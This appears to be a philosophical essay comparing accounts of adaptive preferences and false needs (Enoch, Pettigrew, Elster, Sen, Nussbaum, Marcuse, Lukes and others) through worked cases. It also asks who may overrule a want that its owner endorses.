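Enoch sees that his criterion would disqualify too many wants if any causal link to an injustice were enough. For example, a kidnapper might lock a man for years in a room with little but a piano. The man learns to love playing and continues after his release. He might never have touched a piano without the kidnapping, yet his love of it seems to be his own. Enoch says that an injustice disqualifies a want only if the want is sensitive to it *as* an injustice, and that the wrong done to the captive is incidental to how he came to like the piano. He doesn't explain the distinction further,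 but adds that we often know a deviant causal chain when we see one.

The captive would presumably have come to love the piano just as much if avalanches had trapped him with it, which is a good reason to think the injustice was incidental. But Aesop's fox would have given up on the grapes just as readily if a storm had put them out of reach. If this reasoning clears the captive's preference of suspicion, it seems to clear the fox's too.

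A possible repair is to disqualify a want only if it responds to what made the treatment wrong. Aesop wronged the fox by depriving him of grapes, and the fox's preference is a response to that deprivation. The kidnapper wronged the captive by taking away his freedom, but the captive's taste for the piano is a response to the piano. If he had instead stopped wanting to go outside, that change would fail the test. The repair also gives the right result for the self-starving woman. Her society wrongs her by treating her hunger as less important than her husband's pleasure, and she has come to see it that way too.

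### Misfortune, and injustice everywhere

A fox who loses his grapes to a storm and a fox who loses them to a thief may have the same thoughts and feelings, so it is odd that only the second should end up with a preference that isn't his own. Enoch accepts a similar result for people. On his view, if someone has learned to settle for very little through unjust hardship, their modest wants are nonautonomous. If the hardship was nobody's fault and they have no inner conflict about wanting so little, their wants may be fully autonomous.

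Imagine two villages whose streams dried up a generation ago, one because of a drought and the other because a landowner illegally diverted the water. In both, people have stopped wanting gardens. When a woman in the second village learns about the landowner, she has good reason to be angry and to ask for compensation. It's less clear that she has more reason than a woman in the first village to wonder whether she really dislikes gardening, since both lost interest because there was no water.

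Who caused the shortage matters more when someone wants to rely on the resulting preference. Aesop can't defend himself by pointing out that the fox no longer wants the grapes, and the landowner can't justify keeping the stream by saying that nobody misses it. Enoch's criterion explains this well, but he also applies it to people who did not cause the preference. Suppose someone lies to a talented musician about her prospects, so that she comes to prefer philosophy and tells a friend to take her instruments. Enoch thinks her consent may lack its full force even if the friend was not the liar. He grants that an innocent friend may not know about the lie, which could affect whether the friend acts wrongly. But the principle that a wrongdoer may not profit from a want he produced gives no reason to treat the friend like the liar. Enoch needs the stronger claim that the want is not the musician's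 own, and the case of the two villages casts some doubt on that.

Whether a hardship is a misfortune or an injustice can also depend on what the government could have done about it. If the government could easily have dug a well in the first village and didn't bother, its people may be victims of injustice too. A dispute about whether their wants are autonomous then becomes a dispute about what governments owe drought victims.

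On a demanding theory of justice, injustice has helped shape almost everyone's wants. Enoch replies that many wants would then be less than fully autonomous, which he finds sad but not implausible, and that the fault would lie with politics and perhaps the human condition rather than his theory. This answer is fair as long as the shortfalls in autonomy are mostly small. It is less convincing when a serious injustice strongly influenced a want that still seems perfectly healthy.

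Enoch allows that a want shaped by injustice can later become a person's own. Pettigrew mentions a lesbian in Britain in 2012 who came to prefer being unmarried because the law did not let her marry the woman she loved. Suppose the law changes, she understands how the old law shaped her preference, and after thinking it over she still doesn't want to marry. On Enoch's view, her preference can now become autonomous. He suggests that the person may need to endorse the want while understanding the original injustice, and that injustice must not have tainted her motives for endorsing it.

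This proviso separates Enoch from Bruckner, who would also ask people to reflect on where their preferences came from. Without it, the self-starving woman could make her hunger autonomous simply by approving of her upbringing. The proviso requires her to find a standard that her upbringing did not give her, but Enoch doesn't say how she or anyone else could tell that she had found one.

### Whether the criterion is circular

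Enoch's criterion depends on a theory of injustice, and Pettigrew suspects that such a theory may depend in turn on the criterion. He imagines a society in which the roles open to women involve caring for others, while the roles open to men reward self-interest. The women grow up moderately altruistic and the men moderately selfish, and everyone gets a role that suits them. Pettigrew says that if the women's preferences are sound, we would hesitate to call the society oppressive, because it satisfies them. But on Enoch's account, their preferences are sound only if the society didn't oppress the women in forming those preferences. Pettigrew worries that there may then be no fact of the matter about whether the society is oppressive or whether the preferences are sound.

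Enoch's criterion is circular only if satisfying people's preferences helps to make a society just. He forbids defining the injustice by the loss of autonomy it is meant to explain, and he can say that closing a career to women violates their rights whether or not any of them want that career. Pettigrew's example is then a case of oppression, and the women's contentment doesn't count in its favour. But Enoch then needs a view of what people are entitled to that doesn't depend on what they want, much as Nussbaum does. A liberal who wants to avoid such a view can't use his criterion. Enoch doesn't mind this, because he thinks obvious injustices will be enough to settle most cases.

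### Pettigrew: the mechanism matters

Pettigrew's more damaging objection is that oppression can produce wants that seem fully autonomous. A gay man in a violently homophobic society prizes self-sufficiency, but grudgingly joins a group of activists because he realises he can't stop the street attacks and police intimidation alone. Over time he comes to value working with them, until he would choose it even if he could defeat the oppression by himself. His preference has adapted because of an injustice to him, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the choices based on it nonautonomous.

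Pettigrew also describes a sexist society that believes boys have innate moral wisdom and so never corrects them. It gives girls plenty of freedom but scolds and punishes them when they are selfish, cruel or violent. As a result, the men grow up with rotten values and the women with sound ones. Pettigrew is reluctant to say that the women's choices lack any autonomy, even though their values come from a society that thinks less of them.

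That judgement conflicts with one of Enoch's arguments against content tests, that good wants lack autonomy if someone instils them by unjust means. Perhaps both philosophers are right about different means. Hypnotising an adult into kindness seems to bypass their judgement in a way that scolding a child for cruelty does not, whatever the motive for the scolding. If so, a want's autonomy depends on how the means work on people as well as on whether they are unjust.

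In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, Pettigrew (2026) sorts the mechanisms that form preferences into those that can ground effective consent and those that can't. He gives several examples in a shorter essay with the same title on the Blog of the APA.

In one example, a host offers a visitor an ornament. The host's family punished them as a child whenever they sought anything for their own enjoyment, and as a result the host always wants other people to have what they want. In such a family, becoming truly selfless is safer than pretending to be, because a pretender may slip up. Pettigrew thinks it would be somewhat wrong for the visitor to take the ornament, but much less wrong than getting it by threatening the host.

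In another case, a seriously ill patient consents to an operation that could cure or kill them. They take the risk because the illness will leave them unable to work, and they have learned from films, novels, school lessons and their parents that only a productive life has value. The patient has never met another way of thinking, so nobody needs to punish dissent. Pettigrew believes their consent is also less than fully effective.

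Pettigrew contrasts these cases with Holt, who has never wanted children. Holt's society penalises childless people in many ways, and Holt's partner adds to the pressure. Holt gives in and has a child, still not wanting one, but raising the child changes Holt's mind. Holt finds that games that had seemed dull and repetitive are a way of forming a bond, and comes to see correcting the child less as confrontation and more as helping someone discover who they want to be. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, he says, that consent is fully effective.

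Holt has changed by paying attention to the thing itself. Pettigrew compares this with an example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, in which a woman called M. first finds her daughter-in-law unpolished and undignified but, after thinking about her more carefully, comes to see her as refreshingly simple and spontaneous. Fear of punishment leaves people little room to decide for themselves what to prefer. People deprived of information may still have that freedom but lack the knowledge they need to use it. Forcing someone into long contact with a thing can be a serious wrong, but it may still leave them free to make up their own mind about it.

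This explains the captive pianist better than Enoch's remark about deviant causal chains does. The kidnapper forced the man to spend years with a piano, and the man found out that he liked it by playing it. The activist also came to value collective work by doing it.

The distinction is harder to apply to people whose minds we can't inspect. Holt can't give the child back, and so has a strong motive to think well of parenthood. Pettigrew lists after-the-fact rationalisation as another way preferences form, and a parent who has rationalised may look just like one who has paid attention. Elster had the same trouble distinguishing a farm labourer who had learned to appreciate the city from one who had only got used to it.

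Attention also does not always seem to make a want someone's own. The self-starving woman watches her husband and sons enjoy their dinner every evening. She might come to see generosity in what had once looked to her like waste, much as M. revised her view of her daughter-in-law. Pettigrew could answer that she was never free to reach the opposite conclusion, because if she had decided that the custom was foolish, she would have faced disapproval and known of no other household to point to. Holt, by contrast, might have looked just as closely at parenthood and found it as dull as they had feared. On this reading, attention supports consent only when the person could also have come to dislike what they attended to.

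That condition does not involve injustice. Pettigrew finds it natural to think that only unjust social pressure raises the problem, but he sets aside natural pressure and the pressure of a just society. If room and materials for judgement are what matter, though, a child raised in isolation by loving parents with three books may be no better placed to consent to the surgery than Pettigrew's patient. The account would then treat the two dry villages alike, which seems right. But it would lose much of its connection with false consciousness, because it could discount people's consent even if nobody had wronged them.

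### Whether adaptation is a red herring

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic.

Enoch's example of the two foxes supports his view. Both foxes adapt in the same way, so if only Aesop's victim ends up with a nonautonomous preference, adaptation can't explain the difference. Injustice can also spoil a choice without any adaptation. Enoch describes a badly paid Walmart employee who bases his political choices on the belief that he lives in a land of unlimited opportunity, although nobody in his family has ever gone to college. Enoch doubts that this man's preferences are exactly adaptive, but still thinks his choices fail to manifest the value of autonomy, because an unjust society has spread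 the false beliefs behind them.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* answers Dorsey by looking for a fault in the adaptation itself, as with the driver who cares less about fuel economy once the efficient car is unavailable. Enoch finds a similar fault. If someone offers a man a fortune to believe that the number of stars is even, he has a reason to acquire the belief but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, someone who finds that she will never be a great composer may have a good reason to stop longing for that life, because the longing makes her miserable. But her misery doesn't show that composing is less worthwhile than she thought.

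This does seem to be a slight fault in adaptation as such. Enoch adds that adapting may be sensible overall, and that philosophers disagree about whether such reasons are of the wrong kind. He also denies that responding to these reasons makes a preference less autonomous. If the composer now truly prefers philosophy, nobody has grounds to respect her choice of career less.

Adaptation matters more as a problem of evidence. If a woman would have come to prefer whatever portion her village gave her, her preference for a small one doesn't show that it is enough for her. This is true whether the village is unjust or only poor. Dorsey can agree, because a want can be poor evidence of what is good for someone without being a bad want to have. He seems right that something other than adaptation must explain what is wrong with the self-starving woman's preference. But anyone who uses people's wants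 to judge how much food they need still has to know which wants have adapted.

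## The same wants judged by each account

Circumstances shape nearly every want, so each account needs a further condition for calling a shaped want faulty. Elster's condition is that a blind psychological process produced the want, Sen and Nussbaum's is that the person lacks a basic good, and Marcuse's is that the want comes from a social interest in holding people back.

| | Elster | Sen and Nussbaum | Marcuse |
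|---|---|---|---|
| What causes the want | A drive to escape frustration when an option is out of reach | Habit, upbringing, low expectations and lack of information | Repressive interests, working through goods, media and upbringing |
| Direction of change | Wants shrink, often below what is available | Wants shrink, or never form | Wants for goods multiply |
| Where the fault lies | In the process | In what the person accepts going without | In the need's source and its effect on society |
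| Whether the person can detect it | Not while it happens, though new options may reveal it | Often, with information, company or experience of something better | Hardly, while society keeps satisfying the need |
| Remedy | Wider options, or deliberate character planning where options can't widen | Guaranteed capabilities, education, paid work and political activity | A different organisation of work and production, after which people judge their own needs |

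The table simplifies Marcuse's view of the direction of change, because he also thought that affluent societies suffocate the needs that "demand liberation". For example, a man may want a third car but never think to want a shorter working week.

Marcuse is also unusually pessimistic about whether people can detect the fault. Steven Lukes, in *Power* (2005), shares Marcuse's concern with how rulers gain from what people want, but denies that anyone's thinking is ever wholly one-dimensional. He argues that power over people's wants affects particular areas of life and is never more than partly effective. He cites the feminist philosopher Susan Bordo, who points out that people who diet or have cosmetic surgery often know very well what their culture rewards. Their happiness and income may depend on meeting its standards.

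### Two workers

Suppose a woman carries bricks for less pay than the men beside her and is content with her wage. Elster would need to know whether she ever hoped for more. If she asked for equal pay at twenty, was refused, and by thirty had decided that the men's wages weren't worth having, her preference has adapted in his sense. If she never thought of equal pay, his mechanism doesn't explain her contentment.

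Sen and Nussbaum would treat these two histories alike, because in both the woman accepts unfair pay and has no chance to learn the skilled work that the kiln reserves for men. Enoch would also find a fault in either case if the unfair treatment helped produce her contentment.

Marcuse's definition fits her awkwardly. Her acceptance of a low wage helps perpetuate an injustice and benefits the kiln's owner, but it is not a need, and it brings her none of the euphoria Marcuse describes. A need to be thought modest and undemanding would fit the definition better, if the people who profit from her modesty had taught her to feel that need.

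The second worker is an engineer who earns enough to live well. He works most Saturdays to pay for watches, phones and a car he has seen advertised. This is close to Marcuse's standard example, since the engineer's needs prolong his toil and other people profit from them. Sen and Nussbaum would find nothing missing from his life unless working Saturdays damaged his health or left him no time to play with his children. Even then, they would make sure he could refuse overtime without losing his job, and leave the decision to him.

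Elster's theory of sour grapes doesn't apply to the engineer, whose many unsatisfied wants suggest that he has *not* adapted. But Elster also describes people with a compulsive appetite for novelty, using an example from the economist C. C. von Weizsäcker. In whole numbers, someone starts with 4 units of one good and 12 of another, and welcomes any exchange that gives him more of whichever he has less of. He moves to 6 and 4, then 2 and 6, then 3 and 2. Each exchange looks like an improvement to him, but he ends up with less of both goods than he started with. Elster writes that, metaphorically speaking, such drives have the person rather than the person having them. If the engineer loses interest in each watch as soon as he sees the next one, Elster has grounds for calling his wants nonautonomous, although they are the reverse of adaptive.

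### A monk, and a surgeon who dislikes luxury

A man gives up a good job at thirty, enters a monastery and trains himself to want very little. Elster has no objection in principle, because the monk knows what he is doing. One of the epigraphs to the title chapter of *Sour grapes* draws the contrast with the fox, whose remark about the grapes would be good Buddhism if he had reached it by seeing through the illusion of desire rather than through an illusion about the grapes.

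Elster has two reservations about such training. A desire to master one's desires may itself lack autonomy, since some people are addicted to willpower. He also thinks the Buddhists are mistaken about happiness, which he believes requires wanting some things slightly beyond one's means. A monk who wanted nothing he lacked might be fully autonomous but less happy than he could have been.

For Sen and Nussbaum, it matters whether the monk could leave and find enough to eat. They would worry more about an orphan whose relatives left him at the monastery at age six and who has no other way to support himself, even if he grew up just as serene.

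Marcuse would have little reason to object to a monk who needs few goods, but he might object to what the monastery teaches. Lukes notes that the world's religions have often encouraged people to accept the existing order as natural, though they have also inspired people to change it. If a landlord paid for the monastery and the monks told his tenants that wanting more land is a delusion, the tenants' modest wants would help keep them poor, even though the same wants in the monk may do no harm.

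The fourth case is a surgeon who grew up in two rooms with five siblings. She is now rich and dislikes expensive hotels, restaurants and jewellery. Luxury is not a basic good, so Sen and Nussbaum would object only if she counted heating or dental care as luxuries. Marcuse might even approve, since her tastes create no need for extra work.

Her case is harder for Elster's theory. She passes his test of being free to do otherwise, although an earlier lack of options may explain her preference. The same is true of the woman who still doesn't want a job years after employers began to hire women. If she had only adapted, Elster would expect her dislike of luxury to reverse when she became rich, but it didn't. Mongin uses the Industrial Revolution to show that Elster's signs of autonomy can also conflict. After industrialisation, people's favourite society is one they can't yet have, which suggests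 that their wants are autonomous. But they have also reversed their ranking of the old society and the new one, which violates Elster's formal condition for autonomy.

The surgeon may have nothing to worry about. Reviewing *Sour Grapes* in the London Review of Books in 1983, the political philosopher Brian Barry observed that most of us tend to acquire a taste for what we can get and lose our taste for what we can't. He asked why Elster should call this irrational rather than "non-rational but fortunate". Barry suspected that the irrational cases have some extra feature, such as self-delusion. The surgeon is deluded if she has convinced herself that all grand hotels are dirty, but lucky if she just sleeps better in a plain room.

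Elster could reply that her preference is nonautonomous even if it is not irrational. But Barry points out that the book defines autonomous desires only as those that remain after excluding desires with an irrational origin. Elster would therefore have to show that her dislike of luxury arose irrationally before concluding that it was not autonomous.

### A healthy habit that began with a lie

An insurance company falsely tells a customer that nearly all his neighbours walk for an hour a day. The claim shames him into going for walks, and within a year he is fitter and would hate to stop.

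His preference isn't a case of sour grapes, because somebody else planned the change and he could always have gone for a walk. Elster nevertheless condemns the deliberate manipulation of wants "out of hand" because it violates autonomy. He adds that manipulation may also reduce welfare, though in this case it has increased welfare.

On Nussbaum's view, the customer is better off in one respect because he is healthier. Her list of capabilities also includes practical reason, which is the ability to form and examine a plan for one's own life. The company showed little respect for this ability when it lied to him. She can therefore object to the lie without objecting to the habit.

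Marcuse would be suspicious if an employer had spread the lie so that staff could endure longer shifts. But it would be strange to call the customer's need for exercise false for that reason when exercise does him so much good. One could object to the longer shifts instead.

As a child, the surgeon had an adaptive preference that was not a false need. Suppose that at twelve she longed for a bicycle, learned that her parents couldn't afford one, and came to prefer walking without noticing the change. When an uncle gave her a bicycle, her old preference returned within a day. Nobody had gained from her preference for walking, and it had not helped to sustain any injustice. The engineer's wants may be false needs without being adaptive, because they grew with his salary and he hasn't given up anything out of reach.

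Some wants may be both adaptive preferences and false needs. If a landlord's tenants once hoped for more land but now say they are happy with what they have, their contentment spares them frustration and also protects the landlord's estate. Elster and Lukes disagree about which of these effects explains the contentment.

### Whether a benefit to rulers explains a want

In the 1974 first edition of his book, Lukes suggested that the supreme exercise of power is to make other people have the desires one wants them to have. He calls this the *third dimension* of power. The first two are winning open conflicts and keeping grievances off the political agenda. He wrote that control of information, the mass media and the ordinary socialisation of children can shape desires in this way, without anything like *Brave New World*.

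Elster quotes this passage and finds it ambiguous. Lukes might mean that rulers deliberately produce the desires that suit them, which would be a *purposive* explanation. Or he might mean that people have these desires because the desires benefit the rulers, whether or not anyone planned it. That would be a *functional* explanation, and it needs more support than it usually gets. In the case of the tenants, it would have to establish four things:

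1. The tenants are resigned to having little land.
2. Their resignation benefits the landlord.
3. Because of this benefit, the landlord or some institution behaves differently.
4. That behaviour helps to keep the tenants resigned.

The first two claims alone show only that the landlord is lucky to have such tenants. The other two describe a *feedback mechanism*, in which the benefit helps maintain its own cause. Natural selection provides such a mechanism in biology. Animals whose hearts worked better left more offspring, so biologists can explain hearts by their usefulness. Mongin points out that social scientists have no equally general mechanism, so they must show one in each case. Barry agrees with Elster here, and calls a functional explanation without a feedback loop "a promissory note drawn on a causal account".

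Elster also rejects the purposive explanation, relying on the historian Paul Veyne's study of authority in the ancient world. He argues that rulers can produce useful beliefs and values in their subjects, but only if they are not trying to. He calls these states of mind *essentially by-products*, meaning that trying to bring them about prevents them from arising. For example, an emperor who builds temples out of piety may win his subjects' reverence, but one who builds them for effect may lose it if his subjects realise why he did so.

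Elster argues instead that resignation arises in the ruled themselves. Their frustration would be dangerous for the rulers and intolerable for the ruled, but he thinks the ruled adapt only because they would find it intolerable. They may even invent an ideology that justifies their oppression, though that doesn't mean they created the oppression itself.

This explanation also cites a benefit, the relief the tenants get from giving up hope, so Elster must also supply a mechanism. His is the reduction of cognitive dissonance, though experiments on it provide little direct evidence about people whom others have kept poor for decades.

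### Lukes's replies

Lukes first denies that resignation is essentially a by-product. He sees no reason why rulers could not deliberately teach people to accept their lot, though he agrees that claiming they did so requires evidence. He seems right, since rulers can hide their purpose or appoint teachers who sincerely believe in obedience. Elster's own position also supports Lukes, because there would be no need to condemn the manipulation of wants if nobody could do it.

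Barry thinks Elster exaggerates the by-product idea in other cases too. Elster claims that jury service would stop educating citizens if jurors thought education was its main purpose. But jurors might work hard at reaching the right verdict because they know they will learn nothing otherwise.

Lukes's second reply is that power need not be intentional. A landlord who has never thought about his tenants' desires may still influence them through his control of their homes and jobs. That may be a good reason to define power broadly, but it doesn't explain how his position affects what they want. Lukes himself complains that words like "socialization" and "internalization" often conceal the lack of an explanation. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu held that domination works through dispositions that social life has inscribed in people's bodies, and Lukes likewise asks whether this is more than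 a suggestive metaphor.

His third reply is that feedback mechanisms may encourage subjects to serve their rulers' interests. He doesn't describe one here, but we can construct a good example from John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women* (1869), which he goes on to discuss. Mill wrote that men wanted willing obedience from women and used "the whole force of education" to get it. He also observed that a wife depended on her husband for every pleasure, and that a woman could generally gain social standing only through a man.

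Under those conditions, parents who wanted their daughter to do well had a reason to bring her up to please men, even if they disliked men's power. If men preferred submissive wives, independent women would have found it harder to marry, and other parents would have noticed. Men's interest in submission would then have helped to keep women submissive without any man planning it. Mill's account is a sketch without measurements, but it has the structure Elster asks for.

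Mongin would add that once somebody has described such a mechanism, the benefit explains nothing further. On this account, women stayed submissive because of whom men married and how parents responded. Lukes could accept this, because men would have made those choices in pursuit of their own interests, which is the connection he wants to establish.

### Advertising and the survival of firms

Advertisers openly intend to make people want things, and Elster accepts intentions as explanations, so the engineer's desire for a watch may need no feedback mechanism. This might make Marcuse's task seem easier than Lukes's, but Marcuse would still need evidence that the advertisement succeeded. He would also need evidence that someone advertised watches to keep engineers too busy to question how their society organises work, since the watchmaker's intention is to sell a watch.

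Competition between firms could also provide a feedback mechanism. A hundred phone makers might try different campaigns without knowing which will work. If a few campaigns happen to make customers ashamed of last year's model, the firms running them will sell more phones and expand, and their rivals will copy them or close. After ten years, most phone advertising might encourage people to replace their phones every year, although nobody foresaw this at the start. The profit from this want would help explain why the campaigns that produce it survive.

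This mechanism selects campaigns that make money, not campaigns that make people docile. If docile workers are good for business, every employer benefits from them, so a firm that paid to pacify the public would gain little over its competitors. Marcuse needs a mechanism that rewards a firm for the compliance it produces. An employer might lend workers money to buy houses, find that people with large debts seldom strike, and so lend more. If firms that did this outlasted firms that didn't, the workers' need for a house of their own would persist partly because it kept them at work.

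### Power or luck

The political scientist Keith Dowding offers another way to describe people who gain from others' resignation. He distinguishes power from *systematic luck*, which people have when the structure of society gives them what they want whether or not they act. His example is capitalists in a democracy, who may benefit because politicians with short time horizons don't dare attempt a transition to socialism. A landlord whose tenants talked themselves out of wanting land would be lucky in the same way.

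Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, object that chance is not a plausible explanation when outcomes keep matching the interests of one group. Businesses influence politicians just by operating, since a government's chances of re-election depend on what businesses do. The Scandinavian countries show that voters and politicians can choose a different distribution of income. Lukes and Haglund argue that calling inequality luck discourages people from asking who made the choices behind it.

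The objection about chance is partly unfair to Dowding, who says that systematic luck is closer to fortune or destiny than to chance. The Scandinavian comparison is still a good reason not to treat the structure of society as fixed, but it doesn't show that the people who benefit from the structure also produced the wants that go with it.

Lukes and Haglund come closer to showing this with an example from the writer Thomas Frank. Republicans often presented repealing the American estate tax as a way to help small farmers, although farms made up only a tiny percentage of the assets taxed each year. If farmers wanted repeal because they believed this claim, people with an interest in repeal had deliberately helped create the want.

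### Evidence that would decide

Researchers would first have to establish that the tenants are really resigned. James Scott, a political scientist who studied peasants and slaves, argued that subordinate people often only pretend to accept their position. One of his examples is the wise Ethiopian peasant who bows deeply to a great lord and silently farts. Lukes replies that pretence is only one of many possible responses, and asks about all the unwise peasants. The tenants' behaviour when the landlord is away, or their votes in a secret ballot, would be better evidence than what they say to his agent.

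If the resignation is real, researchers could compare tenants who lack land because a landlord owns it with farmers who lack it because the sea has flooded it. Elster would expect both groups to lose interest in owning more land, since both are frustrated. If only the tenants did, or if they did so much faster, that would suggest the landlord's actions had contributed. Researchers could also check whether tenants are more content on estates where landlords pay for schools and preachers than on equally poor estates where they don't. They would need to know how content the tenants were before the landlord started paying, because he might pay for preachers only where tenants were restless.

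One could test for feedback by looking at what happens when the benefit ends. Suppose a new crop makes ambitious tenants more profitable than contented ones. If landlords' interests had been sustaining the teaching of contentment, it should decline, perhaps after a delay, even if the tenants' options stay the same. If the tenants had adapted only to spare themselves frustration, their resignation should continue until they can get more land.

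Dowding suggests telling powerful beneficiaries from merely lucky ones by whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests. Lukes and Haglund describe plenty of responses, such as American companies that sack workers for trying to form a union and face only mild penalties. These show that the companies have power, but not that they have shaped anyone's wants, since a worker who stays out of a union for fear of dismissal may still want one very much.

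Farmers' support for repealing the estate tax would be easier to study. Researchers could tell a random half of the farmers in a study how few farms pay the tax, then ask all of them whether they want it repealed. If support was lower among those told the figure, the want depended partly on a false belief. Blaming the campaign would also require evidence that the farmers got the belief from it.

Elster seems right about what a good explanation requires, and Lukes seems right that rulers can sometimes provide it. *Belief, Bias and Ideology*, the last chapter of Elster's 1983 book, leaves room for Lukes's point by defining an ideology as a set of beliefs or values that can be explained by a social group's position or interest. The two explanations of resignation can also apply to the same case. Tenants may give up hope to spare themselves pain, the landlord may then renew the leases of those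 who seem content, and their children may grow up among contented neighbours.

### Where the accounts conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once one asks what each account is trying to explain. Lukes similarly holds that what counts as people's "real interests" depends on what is being explained, and he doubts that a single list is correct for every purpose. They may be material interests in an economic explanation of why workers compromise with employers, and central capabilities in a study of secluded women. It could also be true of the brick carrier that she stopped wanting equal pay because the wish was painful, that she is entitled to equal pay anyway, and that her silence helps the owner to keep underpaying women.

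But Elster and Marcuse can't both be right about whether a person can make an imposed need their own. Suppose the engineer realises that his industry will never offer a shorter week, so he deliberately trains himself to enjoy long hours and expensive watches. This looks like character planning, which Elster regards as compatible with autonomy. Marcuse would still call the engineer's needs false.

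They also draw opposite conclusions from rising wants. Elster welcomes them in the early stages of industrialisation, and dismisses as "falsely sophisticated" the idea that the pursuit of material welfare lacked autonomy from the start. Marcuse treats the desire for ever more goods as a means of control. The two could agree about a mill worker in 1840 who wanted a second pair of shoes, because Marcuse judges needs by what a society could provide at the time. They could also agree about the engineer, since Elster thinks the pursuit of goods eventually becomes an addiction. But neither explains how to tell when a society has reached that point. For any period in between, Elster would see the same new want as a sign of freedom, and Marcuse would see it as a sign of repression.

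Elster and Nussbaum disagree about whether the origin of a want matters when a government decides what to provide. Two women might both say they don't want to learn to read, though one gave up the wish when her school closed and the other never had it. Elster's theory gives a reason to discount only the first woman's preference, while Nussbaum would offer both women lessons.

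## Who may overrule a want its owner endorses

If a woman turns down Nussbaum's offer of reading lessons, someone has to decide whether her answer stands. Critics often suspect that people who call wants false or adaptive would like to make that decision for her. As Nussbaum notes in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, opponents call feminists totalitarian for challenging what women say they want, and accuse them of brainwashing women who already had their own ideas of what was right. One can set out the complaint as an argument:

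1. To call a person's want defective is to license others to override it.
2. Nobody has the standing to override what a competent adult wants for her own life.
3. So nobody should call such a want defective.

### What the charge licenses

The first premise is mistaken because judging a want to be defective is different from overriding it. A doctor may think that a patient is refusing a blood transfusion out of superstition and still have no right to give him one. There are also many ways to respond to a defective want without overriding it, such as offering information or better options, or declining to take advantage of it. A dinner guest who suspects that his hostess has learned to starve herself can refuse to take her portion.

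Enoch agrees that an unjust history is never in itself a reason to interfere with a choice. But he accepts a weaker version of the premise. We usually have a reason to leave people's choices alone because they express those people's own commitments. If injustice has shaped the commitments, that reason weakens, perhaps to nothing, and other reasons can more easily justify interfering. Enoch calls this conclusion dangerous but thinks it is true.

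He doesn't extend it to people who are making the best of bad options. Suppose a woman becomes a man's third wife because her community would shun her if she stayed single. Taking that option away would only make her situation worse. But her consent to the marriage doesn't excuse the community, because she never agreed to have only those two options.

If officials did treat every such charge as permission to interfere, Enoch would say that this is a good reason not to publicize the charge, but no reason to think it false. He also denies that the charge insults the woman, since the fault lies in her situation and she is still fully an agent.

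The philosopher Serene Khader worries more about how people use such charges. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, she quotes researchers who say that girls in sub-Saharan Africa struggle to finish school because they can't make decisions about their lives and bodies. She argues that equating oppression with a lack of autonomy makes poor women look like bad judges of what should happen to them. Her argument is compatible with Enoch's view, which concerns what follows from the charge, not how aid workers will use it. But an aid worker who has read that a girl can't make decisions may well stop asking her what she wants.

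The second premise is about the critic's standing. The philosopher Michael Rosen asks what entitles critics of false consciousness to assume that they know better than the people they criticise. That is a fair question for an outsider, but people also make the charge about themselves. Nussbaum quotes Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, who wrote in a British prison that Indians had developed the mentality of good servants in a country house, whose highest ambition was promotion to the upper rooms. She uses the passage to show that recognising adaptive preferences need not be a colonial habit. Still, Nehru wrote of "we, or most of us", and many of those he included might have disagreed with him. Being Indian helped give his criticism some authority, but it didn't entitle him to decide for them.

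The premise is also ambiguous, because "override" can mean forcing someone to do something or refusing to treat her want as settling what others owe her. If a court orders the kiln to pay Jayamma the men's wage, it does not force her to do anything, and she can give the extra money away. The premise is plausible if "override" means force, but not if it includes orders like the court's. The argument therefore doesn't show that we should stop calling wants defective, though it does give us reason to be careful about how we act on that judgment.

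### Marcuse's circle

Marcuse accepted something close to the second premise. In *One-Dimensional Man*, he argues that no tribunal could justly claim the authority to decide which needs are true. Individuals must decide for themselves, but only "if and when they are free to give their own answer". He holds that as long as society manipulates them, their answers are not their own.

On Marcuse's account, people can free themselves only by recognising that some of their needs are false, but they can't judge their needs for themselves until they are free, and nobody else may judge for them. Marcuse saw this difficulty. He called any tribunal that would decide people's needs for them reprehensible, but added that our revulsion doesn't settle how dominated people could create the conditions of freedom by themselves.

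A year later, in *Repressive Tolerance*, Marcuse (1965) suggested a way to begin. He argued that free discussion leads towards the truth only if participants can think for themselves. If a magazine prints one favourable and one critical report on the FBI, the favourable one will probably win because readers already have a good opinion of the FBI. He thought people would need information "slanted in the opposite direction" to become autonomous.

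He therefore proposed withdrawing freedom of speech and assembly from groups that promote armament, chauvinism, or racial and religious discrimination, or that oppose extending public services, social security or medical care. In general, society would tolerate movements from the Left but not from the Right. He opposed any censorship of art, and thought it ridiculous to talk of withdrawing tolerance from practices such as planned obsolescence, since the affluent society depended on them. Under his proposal, the engineer who works Saturdays could still buy his watches but might not be allowed to hear a speech against public health care.

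Marcuse argues that everyone who has learned to think rationally and autonomously should draw these distinctions. He expected few such people in a thoroughly indoctrinated society, and he doesn't explain how to identify them. A voter who opposes public medical care may have absorbed propaganda or studied the budget. If her opposition itself counts as evidence of indoctrination, whoever judges her is acting as the tribunal Marcuse rejected.

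A critic in The New York Review of Books remarked that even the Jacobins and Lenin had believed in a temporary dictatorship of the majority, while Marcuse professed one by a minority. In a 1968 postscript, Marcuse denied that he wanted rule by an elite, however intelligent, and said the alternative was to struggle for a real democracy, though he also wrote that giving intellectuals political privileges might be no worse than government by politicians, generals and businessmen. He candidly admitted that his proposal presupposes the goal it is meant to achieve. He said he had begged the question in order to attack the belief that society was already tolerant, but his argument remains circular.

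If freedom comes in degrees, people need not be wholly free before they can judge their own needs. The engineer could work four days a week for three months and find out whether he misses the money. He could then judge his need for overtime a little more freely, even though other influences on him remain. Marcuse comes close to this idea when he hopes to enlarge the small spots where people break through false consciousness and suggests that boycotts and local refusals might prepare the ground. Neither requires silencing the Right. His postscript also asks for the Left to have more than equal time in the media. Adding critics lets listeners compare views and perhaps discover that the critics are wrong, while a ban makes it harder to discover that the censor is wrong.

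### Guaranteed opportunities and the last word

Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by arguing for guaranteed opportunities that people are free to ignore, even for bad reasons. She compares this to religious liberty, where a state can require everyone to respect freedom of conscience without requiring anyone to hold a particular faith.

She describes a Muslim woman, Hamida Khala, who regretted giving up the veil. When a political lobby asked Khala to help make the veil compulsory for all Pakistani women, she vehemently opposed it. She wanted to veil but did not want to take the choice away from others.

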